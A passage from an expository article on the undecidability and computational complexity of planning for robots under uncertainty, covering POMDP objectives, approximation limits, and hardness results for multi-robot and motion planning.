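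If A accepts some word with probability above 1/2, then repeating that word often enough brings B's acceptance probability as close to 1 as desired, so val(B) = 1. If A accepts no word with probability above 1/2, then every word in a plan for B gives the right side at least as good a chance of surviving as the left, even if the plan uses different words at different times. B then rejects at least as often as it accepts, so val(B) ≤ 1/2.

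The value of B is thus either 1 or at most 1/2. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would decide whether A accepts any word with probability above 1/2. This is the emptiness problem, which is undecidable.

The gap can be widened by running k independent copies of B on the same word and accepting only if every copy accepts. This raises each acceptance probability to the power k, so a value of 1 stays 1 and a value of at most 1/2 drops to at most 1/2ᵏ, which is below 0.01 for seven copies. So no algorithm can distinguish the planning problems in which a robot can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 from those in which every plan fails more than 99% of the time.

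This yields the theorem that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved in 1989 with their coin-flipping contest. For any two cutoffs α < β strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can answer "yes" whenever the value is at least β and "no" whenever it is at most α. Such an algorithm would separate the two cases, because 1/2ᵏ is below α with enough copies of B. In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009), Lipton describes the result as showing that randomness can turn a weak model of computation into a universal one.

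The theorem also rules out approximating the value to within any fixed error below 1/2. Fijalkow and colleagues state this for an error of 1/3, but the same argument works for the other errors, because with enough copies such an estimate would show whether the value is 1 or close to 0. A program that always outputs 0.5 is off by at most 0.5, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error bound for all POMDPs.

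Near misses are therefore only part of the reason that planning is undecidable. Michael Rabin showed in 1963 that they do matter, because if every acceptance probability keeps some minimum distance from the threshold, an ordinary finite machine without randomness can recognize the words whose probabilities are above it. But Bertoni, Mauri and Torelli proved in 1977 that no algorithm can tell whether a threshold is isolated in this way. Machine B shows this for a threshold of 1. Its acceptance probabilities approach 1 if A accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and otherwise stay well below 1.

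Searching through longer and longer plans still gives a lower bound that rises toward the true value, but no algorithm gives an upper bound that always falls toward it. With x = 0.51, the value is 1, but a million-letter plan that repeats the same round succeeds with a probability of only about 0.63. Making left wins 19 times as common as right wins takes 74 *sims* per round, and it then takes about 8 × 10²¹ rounds, on average, for one to be decided.

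### The value 1 problem

The value 1 problem is to determine whether a robot can succeed with probability as close to 1 as desired. The corridor robot can. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that no algorithm solves this problem for every robot, because machine B has value 1 exactly if A accepts some word with probability above 1/2, which is undecidable.

Searching does not help much here either, because finding a plan that succeeds with probability 0.999 does not show whether another succeeds with probability 0.9999. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) calls the question of whether plans can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 the "limit-sure" problem. The "almost-sure" problem asks whether a single policy succeeds with probability exactly 1, and an algorithm can solve it, as explained below.

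### Discounted reward

Discounting puts a limit on how much the distant future can matter. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ. The rewards after the first n steps then add up to at most

γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + … = γⁿ / (1 − γ).

Let Vₙ be the highest expected reward over the first n steps and V the highest over the infinite horizon. No policy can earn more than Vₙ in the first n steps or more than γⁿ/(1 − γ) afterward, so

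Vₙ ≤ V ≤ Vₙ + γⁿ / (1 − γ).

A computer can calculate Vₙ exactly because there are finitely many n-step plans. It only needs an n large enough to make the last term smaller than the permitted error. The calculation also yields a near-optimal policy, which is to follow the best n-step plan and then take any actions.

For a discount factor of 0.95 and an error of 0.01, the condition is 0.95ⁿ / 0.05 ≤ 0.01, or 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.0005, which first holds at n = 149. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 45 more steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 917 steps.

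These are not long horizons for a robot, but they allow too many histories for any computer to go through one by one. With two actions and two possible observations, each step has four possible continuations, so there are 4¹⁴⁹, or roughly 10⁹⁰, histories of 149 steps. Real planners use better methods, but Fijalkow and colleagues describe the difficulty for discounted goals as scalability.

The exact threshold question, whether V is greater than some number p, remains undecidable, but only because of ties. If V differs from p, a computer that calculates V more and more precisely will eventually determine which is larger. It runs forever only when V equals p. A tie hardly matters to an engineer, because a robot whose best reward is exactly 50 is about as good as one whose best reward is slightly above 50.

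### What older texts mean by "near-optimal"

Some older texts seem to contradict this. In a survey that first appeared in 1999, Boutilier and colleagues state that finding "optimal or near-optimal solutions" to the discounted problem is undecidable. They cite a 1999 paper by Madani and colleagues, whose abstract extends its undecidability results to "corresponding approximation problems" with no exception for discounting.

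The survey does not define "near-optimal". If it means "within a fixed amount of the best", as a reader will probably assume, the statement is wrong, because the truncation argument above gives an algorithm. The abstract of the longer journal version, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, limits the claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives.

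The older statement is true for relative error. Suppose an algorithm always returned an estimate between half and twice the true value. For the blind robot in the previous section, the best discounted reward is positive if some word exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The estimate would therefore be positive in the first case and 0 in the second, which would solve the emptiness problem. This construction needs negative rewards, though. When no reward is negative, a computer can check whether the robot has any chance of getting a positive reward. If so, Vₙ eventually becomes positive, and the computer can increase n until the error is small compared with Vₙ.

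The gap theorem also applies to rewards when they are not discounted. The previous section's construction for average reward gives a blind robot whose highest long-run average equals the automaton's value. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) describes both computing the long-run average exactly and approximating it as undecidable in general for agents that observe nothing.

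### Staying safe forever

A safety objective has no discounting and no time limit, and its exact threshold question is undecidable, so one might expect approximation to be impossible here too. It is not. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2025), in *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, gave an algorithm that approximates the highest probability of staying safe, to any desired precision, for every POMDP. (The NPLCSs in the title are models of communication over channels that lose messages.)

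Upper bounds are easy to find, because the best chance of surviving n steps falls toward the best chance of surviving forever as n grows. For a lower bound, a computer needs a way to verify that a robot which has survived so far can keep surviving.

Whether the robot can stay safe with certainty depends only on its belief support, the set of states it might be in, and not on how likely each state is. There are finitely many supports, so a computer can list the safe ones in advance. It starts with all the supports that contain no bad state, then crosses out those from which every action might lead to a support that is not on the list. It repeats the crossing out until nothing changes.

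In most situations the robot cannot be certain of staying safe, so the algorithm allows a small probability ε of failure. A belief is nearly safe if it assigns probability at least 1 − ε to some set of states on the list. From such a belief, the robot can act as if it were certainly in one of those states, and it will then stay safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε.

The algorithm explores the possible futures step by step, closing a branch when the robot enters a bad state or its belief becomes nearly safe. The total probability of the open branches shrinks toward zero. In any belief on an open branch, the states whose individual probability is below ε divided by the number of states have a total probability below ε, so the remaining states hold more than 1 − ε. These remaining states cannot form a safe support, or the algorithm would have closed the branch, so every policy starting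 from them risks reaching a bad state. Because there are finitely many supports, this risk cannot be arbitrarily small. There is therefore a fixed β > 0 such that an open branch, unless it closes sooner, ends in a bad state within a fixed number of steps with probability at least β. After k such periods, the open branches have a total probability of at most (1 − β)ᵏ, so for large k the upper and lower bounds are nearly as close as the tolerance allows.

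Suppose a robot stands on a ledge that is equally likely to be sound or crumbling. A crumbling ledge gives way with probability 1/2 at each step, and the robot cannot leave. Its true chance of staying safe forever is 1/2. After three steps without a collapse, its belief that the ledge is sound is 8/9. This belief will never reach 1, so an algorithm that waited for certainty would never finish, but with ε = 1/8, a belief of 8/9 is enough. The upper bound is the probability of surviving three steps, 0.5625, and the lower bound is 7/8 of that, or about 0.492. A smaller ε would bring the bounds closer together.

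The proof shows that the algorithm always stops but gives no useful estimate of when. In an extended version of the work, Bertrand and colleagues write the guaranteed risk as

β = (1 − ε) · min(ν, ε/|S|)^(2^(|S|+1)),

where |S| is the number of states and ν is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With ten states, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, β is about 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴.

The same method fails for reachability because the robot's aim is reversed. A robot trying to avoid bad states runs a risk that no policy can eliminate for as long as its belief is not nearly safe. But a robot trying to reach a target can often remain uncertain for any length of time without reducing its chance of success. Gimbert and Oualhadj's machine returns to its starting state after almost every round, no worse off than before, and can do so a trillion times before the outcome is decided. When a computer stops exploring at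 some depth, the branches that are still open may therefore contain all of the robot's eventual success or none of it.

Staying safe also differs from reaching a target in that some policy always attains the best possible probability of staying safe, while policies may only approach the best probability of reaching a target. A value of 1 for safety therefore means that some policy stays safe with probability exactly 1. The computer can check this from its list of safe supports, so the value 1 problem is decidable for safety.

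### Reaching a target with probability 1

Whether some policy reaches a target with probability exactly 1 is also decidable, and *Revealing POMDPs* lists this problem as EXPTIME-complete. The answer again depends only on supports.

A computer can start with a list of all supports. At each support, it allows only the actions after which every possible observation leads to a support on the list. It then crosses out every support containing a state from which the allowed actions give no chance of reaching the target, and repeats both steps until the list stops changing. From any remaining support, the robot can choose among the allowed actions at random. Its support always stays on the list, and its chance of reaching the target within some fixed number of steps never falls below a positive minimum, so it eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

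For the corridor robot, this procedure gives the answer "no". As long as the robot might be in either corridor, driving could take it to the stairs, from which it can never reach the dock, so the procedure rules out driving. Looking and crossing leave both corridors possible. A better sensor of the same kind would not change the answer, even if it were right 99.999% of the time.

If the robot has a sensor that shows the correct letter half the time and nothing otherwise, it can look until it sees a letter. It can then drive if the letter is A, or cross and start looking again if it is B. This strategy takes it to the dock with probability 1, and would do so even if the letter appeared only once in a thousand looks.

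*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) counts this insensitivity to exact numbers as an advantage, because engineers rarely know the probabilities precisely. But the model must be right about which events are impossible. If the new sensor shows the wrong letter one time in a billion, the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no", even though the robot's behavior is almost the same.

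### Goals about an endless run

Some robots have tasks that never end. Suppose that after each run someone carries the corridor robot back to a corridor chosen by a coin toss. The robot's goal is to dock infinitely many times but fall down the stairs only finitely many times.

The robot can achieve this with probability 1 by waiting for stronger evidence before each drive. Before the first drive it waits until readings of "A" lead by two, before the second until they lead by three, and so on. Its chance of falling is 0.036 on the first drive and 0.009 on the second, and drops by about a factor of four with each later drive. The expected number of falls over the infinite sequence is about 0.05, so the number of falls is finite with probability 1.

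This policy needs a counter that can grow without limit. A finite-memory controller cannot keep requiring stronger evidence, so its chance of falling on each run never drops below some fixed positive number, and if it keeps driving forever, it falls infinitely many times.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a robot can achieve such a goal with probability 1. Suppose that in each run the robot feeds a word to machine B and then stops. Acceptance counts as docking, and rejection or an unfinished result counts as falling. If val(B) = 1, the robot can choose words that fail with probability at most 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, so that only finitely many runs fail. If val(B) ≤ 1/2, every run fails with probability at least 1/2, so infinitely many runs fail. Deciding whether the robot can achieve the goal would therefore solve the value 1 problem.

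Computer scientists describe goals like this as parity objectives. Each state has a number, and the smallest number that occurs infinitely often must be even. In the example, the stairs have the number 1, the dock 2 and everything else 3. Parity objectives can express all ω-regular goals, which include the properties of infinite runs commonly used in verification. One simple case is a Büchi objective, which is to visit certain states infinitely often, as a patrol robot must. Another is a coBüchi objective, which is to visit certain states only finitely often. For example, a robot may bump into things while it is learning its way around but must eventually stop bumping into them.

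According to results collected by Chatterjee and colleagues, an algorithm can decide whether some policy achieves a Büchi objective with probability 1, but no algorithm can decide this for coBüchi objectives. Deciding whether some policy has a positive probability of success is possible for coBüchi objectives but not for Büchi objectives.

They note that the undecidability proofs for these questions rely on policies with infinite memory, which no real controller has. They prove that deciding whether some finite-memory controller achieves a parity objective with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, and so is deciding whether one achieves it with positive probability. This is because if any finite-memory controller works, then one with at most 2^(3d|S|) memory states works too, where |S| is the number of states and d is the number of different priorities (the numbers attached to states). For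 ten states and two priorities, the limit is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. For some coBüchi objectives, a finite-memory controller succeeds, but no controller that remembers only the belief support (the set of states the robot might be in) does.

Restricting robots to finite memory does not make the threshold question decidable. The plans in the emptiness proof are finite words, which a finite-memory controller can carry out, and they may need to be arbitrarily long.

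The table lists the answers for POMDPs in general. Büchi and coBüchi objectives are at least as hard to approximate as reachability, because reaching a target and staying there is a special case of both. A dash means the objective is an expected reward, so there is no event whose probability could be 1.

| Objective | Exact threshold | Approximation within a fixed error | Achievable with probability 1? |
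| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Decidable | Computable, even exactly | – |
| Discounted reward, infinite horizon | Undecidable | Computable | – |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | Not computable | – |
| Staying safe forever | Undecidable | Computable | Decidable |
| Reaching a target | Undecidable | Not computable for any error below 1/2 | Decidable |
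| Visiting states infinitely often (Büchi) | Undecidable | Not computable | Decidable |
| Visiting states only finitely often (coBüchi) | Undecidable | Not computable | Undecidable, but decidable for finite-memory controllers |
| Parity objectives in general | Undecidable | Not computable | Undecidable, but decidable for finite-memory controllers |

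## How hard is the problem when it can be solved at all?

Planning with a deadline is decidable, but the difficulty of finding the best policy depends heavily on what the robot can see. If the robot sees its state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden.

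### A single robot with a deadline

A computer can plan for a POMDP with little memory if it has unlimited time. It can go through the robot's possible histories one at a time, storing only the current history and a few running totals for each of its steps. (The classification assumes that the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.)

The proof of hardness translates logical formulas into planning problems. An example of such a formula is "there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)", where each letter is either true or false and the three parts in brackets are called clauses. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which Lusena and colleagues describe as a game. Player 1 chooses the "there is" variables and tries to make every clause true, while player 2 chooses the "for every"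 variables and tries to make some clause false. The formula is true exactly when player 1 can always win.

In the planning version, the robot is player 1 and a coin replaces player 2. At the start, one clause is chosen at random and hidden from the robot. The robot sets x, sees the coin flip that sets y, and then sets z. It earns a point if the hidden clause holds. The state needs to record only the hidden clause, how many variables have values, and whether the clause already holds, so the number of states stays small.

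If the statement is true, the robot can follow the winning strategy and always earn the point. If it is false, for any policy, some sequence of coin tosses makes a clause fail. The world might have picked that clause, so the robot's expected score is below 1. In the example, the robot can set x to true, wait for y, and give z the opposite value. If it had to set z before seeing y, its expected score would be at most 5/6.

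Hiding the clause is essential. A robot that knew which clause counted could satisfy that one and ignore the others.

### Settling for a near-optimal plan

Approximating the best expected reward is in general no easier than computing it exactly. Lusena and colleagues proved that, for any ε below 1, a polynomial-time algorithm that always estimated this reward to within a fraction ε of its true value would imply P = PSPACE.

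The formula game alone does not prove this, because the robot may still earn 5/6 of a point or more when the statement is false. Lusena and colleagues therefore start from a theorem Adi Shamir published in 1992. It shows how to translate every PSPACE problem into a game against a random opponent that player 1 can win either almost always or almost never. The probability of winning can be, for example, above 99.9% in the first case and below 0.1% in the second, so even a crude estimate would distinguish the two cases.

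A simpler construction is enough for robots that observe nothing. The world again has a hidden, randomly chosen clause, and the robot sets all the variables. If no assignment satisfies all m clauses, the robot fails with probability at least 1/m. The test is repeated m² times, with a new random clause each time, and the robot gets a reward only if it passes every test. A robot that uses a satisfying assignment always gets the reward. If no such assignment exists, the robot's chance of getting it is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which for 20 clauses is about one in a billion. A polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the best result for blind robots would therefore imply P = NP.

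Allowing a fixed error, such as five points, instead of a percentage does not help either, because multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes five points negligible.

When no reward is negative, a computer can quickly check whether the robot has any chance of earning something, because it only has to look for a path of nonzero probability to a reward. It is harder to tell a tiny chance from a near certainty. The hardness result does not cover robots whose every observation narrows the state down to a bounded number of candidates, and Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko found an approximation method for such robots in 1996.

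### Controllers with little memory

Engineers often want a small controller anyway, and fixing the amount of memory in advance makes the threshold problem decidable, though usually still intractable. Requiring only that memory be finite leaves the problem undecidable.

The smallest controllers react only to the latest observation. Finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even when nothing in the world is random. Lusena and colleagues prove this by reduction from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each. In their reduction, the robot visits the clauses in order. At each variable it sees only the variable's name and answers "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the clause, the robot moves on to the next clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause, and after a third wrong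 answer it gets stuck. Since a variable looks the same in every clause, the robot must always give the same answer for it. The robot can therefore get past the last clause if and only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

This world would be trivial for a robot that could count its steps, because it could answer "true" for x in one clause and "false" in the next. Limiting the robot's memory makes the search for a policy much harder here, even though there are fewer policies to search.

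Approximating the best policy is just as hard. Suppose reaching the dead end earns 1 point and reaching the exit earns 20. Every deterministic policy that uses only the latest observation then scores exactly 1 or 20. An algorithm that guaranteed a tenth of the best score would have to return a policy scoring at least 2, and therefore 20, whenever some such policy reached the exit, so it would solve 3-SAT. Even a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a policy at least as good as the average of all such policies would imply P = NP.

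A robot with no memory can sometimes do better by acting at random. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, give an example with two actions, *wait* and *commit*. Each *wait* has a 50% chance of making a blind robot ready, after which it stays ready. *Commit* succeeds if the robot is ready and otherwise causes permanent failure. Always waiting and always committing both fail. A robot that commits with probability 1% at each step, and otherwise waits, succeeds 98% of the time. Lowering the probability of committing brings the success rate as close to 100% as desired.

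The value 1 problem is to decide whether a robot can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It is undecidable when memory is unlimited, but Asadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete for any fixed amount of memory. Their certificate gives each action a rank k, and the robot takes that action with probability proportional to εᵏ. Waiting has a lower rank than committing, so it is more likely when ε is small. An algorithm can check in polynomial time what happens as ε shrinks to zero.

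The threshold problem appears to be harder for randomized controllers. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) gives two proofs that the problem is hard for robots that observe nothing and draw every action from the same fixed distribution.

The first hardness proof uses a robot that jumps between the nodes of a network and is penalized whenever it lands on the node it just left or on one of that node's neighbors. Apart from a constant, its expected penalty is the chance that two nodes drawn independently from its distribution of choices are the same or adjacent. On the eight corners of a cube, choosing evenly among all the corners gives 1/2, while choosing evenly among four corners that share no edges gives 1/4, the lowest possible value. In any network, the robot does best by spreading its choices evenly over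 the largest set of nodes with no two adjacent, and finding the size of that set is NP-hard.

In the second proof, a robot is equally likely to be in any of n rooms and does not know which. It loses cᵢ points per step in room i until it takes the one action that opens that room's door. It should try the doors of rooms with higher cᵢ more often, and its lowest possible expected loss is proportional to (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)². Deciding whether that loss is below a threshold therefore amounts to deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most some number d. The sum may be extremely close to d, and nobody has proved that computing a reasonable number of digits is always enough to decide. When Vlassis and colleagues wrote, the complexity of this square-root problem had been open for at least 35 years. Many researchers expect it to be in P, but a proof that the controller problem is even in NP would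 be a breakthrough.

The controller problem is in PSPACE, because a computer can write it as a system of polynomial inequalities in the action probabilities. Asadi and colleagues cite later work showing that, for any fixed amount of memory, the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of problems equivalent to this one is called ETR, for "existential theory of the reals", and lies between NP and PSPACE.

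### Compact descriptions

These results measure time and memory against the number of states. The problems move to higher complexity classes when the input describes the states by a list of features. Littman and colleagues report that with this compact description, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete even if the robot always sees the full state. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Lusena and colleagues showed that approximating the best policy to within a fixed additive error is also EXPTIME-hard.

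Compact descriptions also make it hard to evaluate a given plan exactly. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions succeeds with a given probability is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. PP consists of the problems of deciding whether a polynomial-time computation outputs "yes" for more than half of the possible coin tosses. Simulating the plan a few thousand times quickly gives a good estimate, but it does not reliably show which side of a threshold the true probability is on. Finding a good sequence is even harder. This problem is complete for NPᴾᴾ, the class of problems an algorithm could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places evaluating and finding small policies for POMDPs with a deadline in the same two classes.

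### Several robots with separate sensors

Two robots that push a box together may each see only part of the scene and have no time to communicate. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for two or more such robots with a deadline is NEXPTIME-complete. The robots share one goal, and a single planner writes all their policies in advance, but each robot must act on its own observations.

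The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The player gets a square board, some types of tile, and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. One corner must have a particular type. The task is to decide whether the whole board can be filled. The input gives the board's width in binary, so 21 digits are enough to specify a board about a million squares wide, with about a trillion squares in total.

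The conference version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman has the simpler construction. Each robot receives the position of a square, generated at random one bit at a time. For the million-wide board, generating both positions takes 80 steps. Each robot then names a tile for its square. The robots lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, tiles that break the rules for adjacent squares, or the wrong tile for the corner. The world has too few states to store both positions, but it can track whether they are equal or adjacent as the bits arrive.

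Each robot sees only its own square and doesn't know which square the other has been given, so the only safe way to answer is from one complete tiling that both have memorized. They can guarantee that they lose nothing if and only if such a tiling exists. A single robot that saw both squares would not need a complete tiling, because it could simply choose two compatible tiles.

The problem remains NEXPTIME-complete even if the robots' combined observations would reveal the full state. The proof for three robots is very simple, because the third robot sees everything but has only one action, which affects nothing. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved the harder case of two robots by making each robot repeat the position of its square, with a hidden check on one of the bits.

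*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXPTIME to the lack of a common belief. Two robots with different histories have different beliefs, and neither knows the other's. A channel that makes every observation public restores the common belief and turns the team back into one controller. However, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that merely allowing messages did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they considered. Some of those classes were already much easier without communication, such as certain goal-directed tasks that take polynomial time.

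### Moving among known obstacles

Real robots also have to move through continuous space, and planning that motion is hard even when nothing is uncertain. LaValle (2020), in *Lower bounds for motion planning*, recounts how John Reif proved in 1979 that finding a collision-free path is PSPACE-hard. The robot in Reif's proof has many dangling parts that must pass through a system of tunnels, and its movements simulate a computer with limited memory. John Canny later showed that the problem is in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete.

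The difficulty in Reif's proof comes from the number of joints. For any fixed number, Canny's algorithm takes polynomial time. Other features can make even simple robots hard to plan for:

- Sliding rectangular boxes around a crowded warehouse is PSPACE-hard, and so is the computer game Sokoban, which is a version of this on a grid.
- Finding the shortest path past fixed obstacles in three dimensions is NP-hard, as Canny and Reif showed in 1987.
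- Reif and Sharir, in *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, proved that avoiding moving obstacles in three dimensions is PSPACE-hard if the robot has a speed limit. This holds even if the robot knows exactly how the obstacles will move and has only a few ways to move itself.

A robot that clears a table has to decide what to pick up, in what order, and how to move its arm each time. Vega-Brown and Roy (2020) found in *Task and Motion Planning Is PSPACE-Complete* that planning tasks and motions together is undecidable without a further condition, even when the robot knows everything and its actions always work.

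The undecidability proof uses a robot whose state is a list of numbers, all of which start at 1. Each action replaces one number v by v/(v + 1), so repeated actions turn 1 into 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The goal is to make the numbers satisfy a polynomial equation. The robot can reach the goal if and only if a related equation has a solution in positive whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Nothing in the robot's world is hidden or random. The problem is undecidable because the steps can get smaller without limit, which no physical robot could carry out.

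Vega-Brown and Roy exclude such cases by requiring, roughly, that each action let the robot reach every point within some fixed distance δ of a suitable location. In a long enough plan, the robot must then take the same action twice from nearly the same place, and the planner can cut the steps in between, which limits the length of the shortest plan. For an arm with seven joints and δ = 0.1, on a scale where each joint's range is 1, the limit is about 4.6 billion steps, multiplied by the number of actions and the number of regions the planner divides the space into. An algorithm can search for plans of this length in polynomial memory by looking for a halfway point, then for a halfway point of each half, and so on. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so combining the two kinds of planning is no harder, by this measure, than either one alone.

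### Moving with errors

Errors in motors and sensors make motion planning harder. Suppose a point-sized robot is told to move in a straight line, but may drift off course within a known margin and slide along any surface it touches. The planner must find a sequence of commands guaranteed to bring the robot to the goal. B. K. Natarajan showed in the 1980s that this kind of planning is PSPACE-hard in three dimensions, and Canny and Reif strengthened the result to NEXPTIME-hard in 1987.

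Donald's *Error Detection and Recovery for Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty* adds errors in the robot's model of its surroundings to those in sensing and control, and gives a framework for finding strategies that succeed despite all three. Donald also found efficient algorithms for some problems in the plane, where the constructions used in the three-dimensional proofs do not fit.

### Obstacles in uncertain places

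A robot may move perfectly but know only roughly where the obstacles are. In *Hardness of 3D Motion Planning Under Obstacle Uncertainty*, Shimanuki and Axelrod asked how hard it is to find the path with the lowest risk of collision. In their model, the obstacles don't move, but the positions of their faces are uncertain and follow normal distributions. The robot chooses its whole path before setting off.

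When the obstacles are known, many planners build a small network of collision-free routes and then find the shortest path through it. The second step is easy because the shortest way from a junction to the goal does not depend on how the robot reached the junction. When obstacle positions are uncertain, however, the safest way onward depends on which obstacles the robot has already passed. Suppose the obstacles are crates, and passing close to one such crate carries a 1% risk of collision. Passing the same crate again at the same distance adds no risk, because if the robot missed it the first time, it will miss it the second time. Passing a different crate with the same risk would bring the total to about 2%.

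Shimanuki and Axelrod use this to translate 3-SAT into a network of routes. Each variable has two obstacles, a "true" one and a "false" one. In the first part of the network, the robot must pass close to one of the two for every variable, and its choices encode an assignment. The second part has a junction for each clause, with one branch for each of the clause's three literals. The branch for x passes the "true" obstacle for x, and the branch for "not x" passes the "false" one. A branch that agrees with the robot's earlier choice adds no risk, because the robot has already been close to that obstacle.

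If some assignment satisfies every clause, the robot can get through both parts by passing close to only one obstacle per variable. Otherwise it has to pass close to at least one more. With ten variables, a risk of 1% for each obstacle that the robot passes closely and 0.1% for each of the others, the totals are

10 × 1% + 10 × 0.1% = 11% and 11 × 1% + 9 × 0.1% = 11.9%.

An algorithm that could always find the safest path could therefore solve 3-SAT, even if it were given the network. In three dimensions, Shimanuki and Axelrod add solid walls to stop the robot from taking shortcuts outside the network, so the result also holds for robots that may move freely.

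The gap between the two totals shrinks as the number of variables grows, so the proof rules out only very precise approximation. An efficient method that always found a path with at most twice the minimum risk would not contradict the proof.

A follow-up paper, *Hardness of 2D Motion Planning Under Obstacle Uncertainty*, proves that the problem is NP-hard even for a point-sized robot in the plane. It remains hard in three dimensions even when each obstacle overlaps with only a few others.

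### A household robot that does not know what exists

In *How Much Does a Household Robot Need To Know*, Nebel, Dornhege and Hertle (2013) considered a household robot that has a map of the rooms, doors and tables but no information about movable objects. To tidy up, it has to find the objects, put each one where it belongs, and wipe the places where it found them.

Planning is undecidable if the number of objects is unlimited, as Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian proved in 1995. Unlimited objects can serve as unlimited memory, so a planning problem can simulate any computer program. If the number of objects is limited, planning is decidable but complete for 2-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Nebel and colleagues credit this result to Rintanen. With 30 yes-or-no features, the number of sets of states that the robot might consider possible has over 300 million digits.

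Nebel and colleagues reduced this complexity in stages. First, their robot records each feature only as true, false or unknown. For 30 features this leaves about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, and planning becomes an EXPTIME problem. However, the robot can no longer remember facts such as "either the cup is broken or the bottle is full". Second, it plans only for the most likely outcome of each action and makes a new plan if something else happens. Each round of planning is then in PSPACE. The robot adds new objects to the plan only when it finds them, so it may wrongly conclude that a task is impossible because it has not yet found a tool it needs.

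Replanning can fail if an early mistake is irreversible. Nebel and colleagues showed that their robot eventually reaches its goal if no possible sequence of events leads to a dead end, the robot can observe everything relevant from close up, and the outcomes it plans for have some chance of happening. Checking for dead ends is PSPACE-complete. They ran the system on a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot, in a two-room test household.

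### What the results rule out

The table shows which of these results exclude a polynomial-time algorithm outright and which do so only if a standard conjecture is true.

| Problem | Class | Polynomial time excluded? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One robot with a deadline, state hidden | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Best deterministic policy using only the latest observation, with a deadline | NP-complete | If P ≠ NP | Lusena and colleagues |
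| Reaching a target with a given probability, fixed memory | ETR-complete | If P ≠ NP | Asadi and colleagues |
| One robot, state visible, compact description | EXPTIME-complete | Yes | Littman and colleagues |
| Several robots with separate sensors and a deadline | NEXPTIME-complete | Yes | Bernstein and colleagues |
| Moving among known obstacles, any number of joints | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE | LaValle |
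| Moving in three dimensions with control errors | NEXPTIME-hard | Yes | LaValle |
| Task and motion planning, with a minimum reach for each action | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE | Vega-Brown and Roy |
| Safest path among uncertain obstacles | NP-hard | If P ≠ NP | Shimanuki and Axelrod |
| Household robot, limited number of objects | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Yes | Nebel and colleagues |

NEXPTIME-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, because NEXPTIME contains EXPTIME, which provably differs from P. NEXPTIME-hardness also rules out exponential time if EXPTIME and NEXPTIME differ, which is conjectured but unproved. The household robot's problem needs more than exponential time regardless of that conjecture, because 2-EXPTIME provably contains problems that cannot be solved in exponential time.

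All these results describe how worst-case computation grows over an infinite family of problems, so they do not show that planning for any particular robot is hard. Lusena and colleagues note that for many POMDPs, existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal, although nobody can guarantee this in advance. Finding a path among known obstacles, for example, is PSPACE-hard, yet planners that sample random positions routinely find paths for robots with many joints, because ordinary rooms do not resemble the tunnels in Reif's proof.

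Positive results can mislead in the same way. LaValle points out that motion planning is in P if we only consider robots whose position takes at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers to describe, a limit no real robot will ever exceed. But the exponent in the polynomial running time depends on that limit, so the result has no practical use.

*Hardness of 2D Motion Planning Under Obstacle Uncertainty* shows that finding the shortest path through a small network becomes NP-hard when obstacles are uncertain. Motion planning was already known to be PSPACE-hard, but engineers managed well by reducing it to this shortest-path problem. The paper therefore argues that its result is more informative about everyday problems than another proof of PSPACE-hardness would be. However, the proof relies on routes that return to the same obstacles much later. If a robot rarely passes an obstacle again after leaving it behind,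 the risks on distant parts of its path are nearly independent, and an efficient planner may still be possible.

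## Which restrictions make planning solvable?

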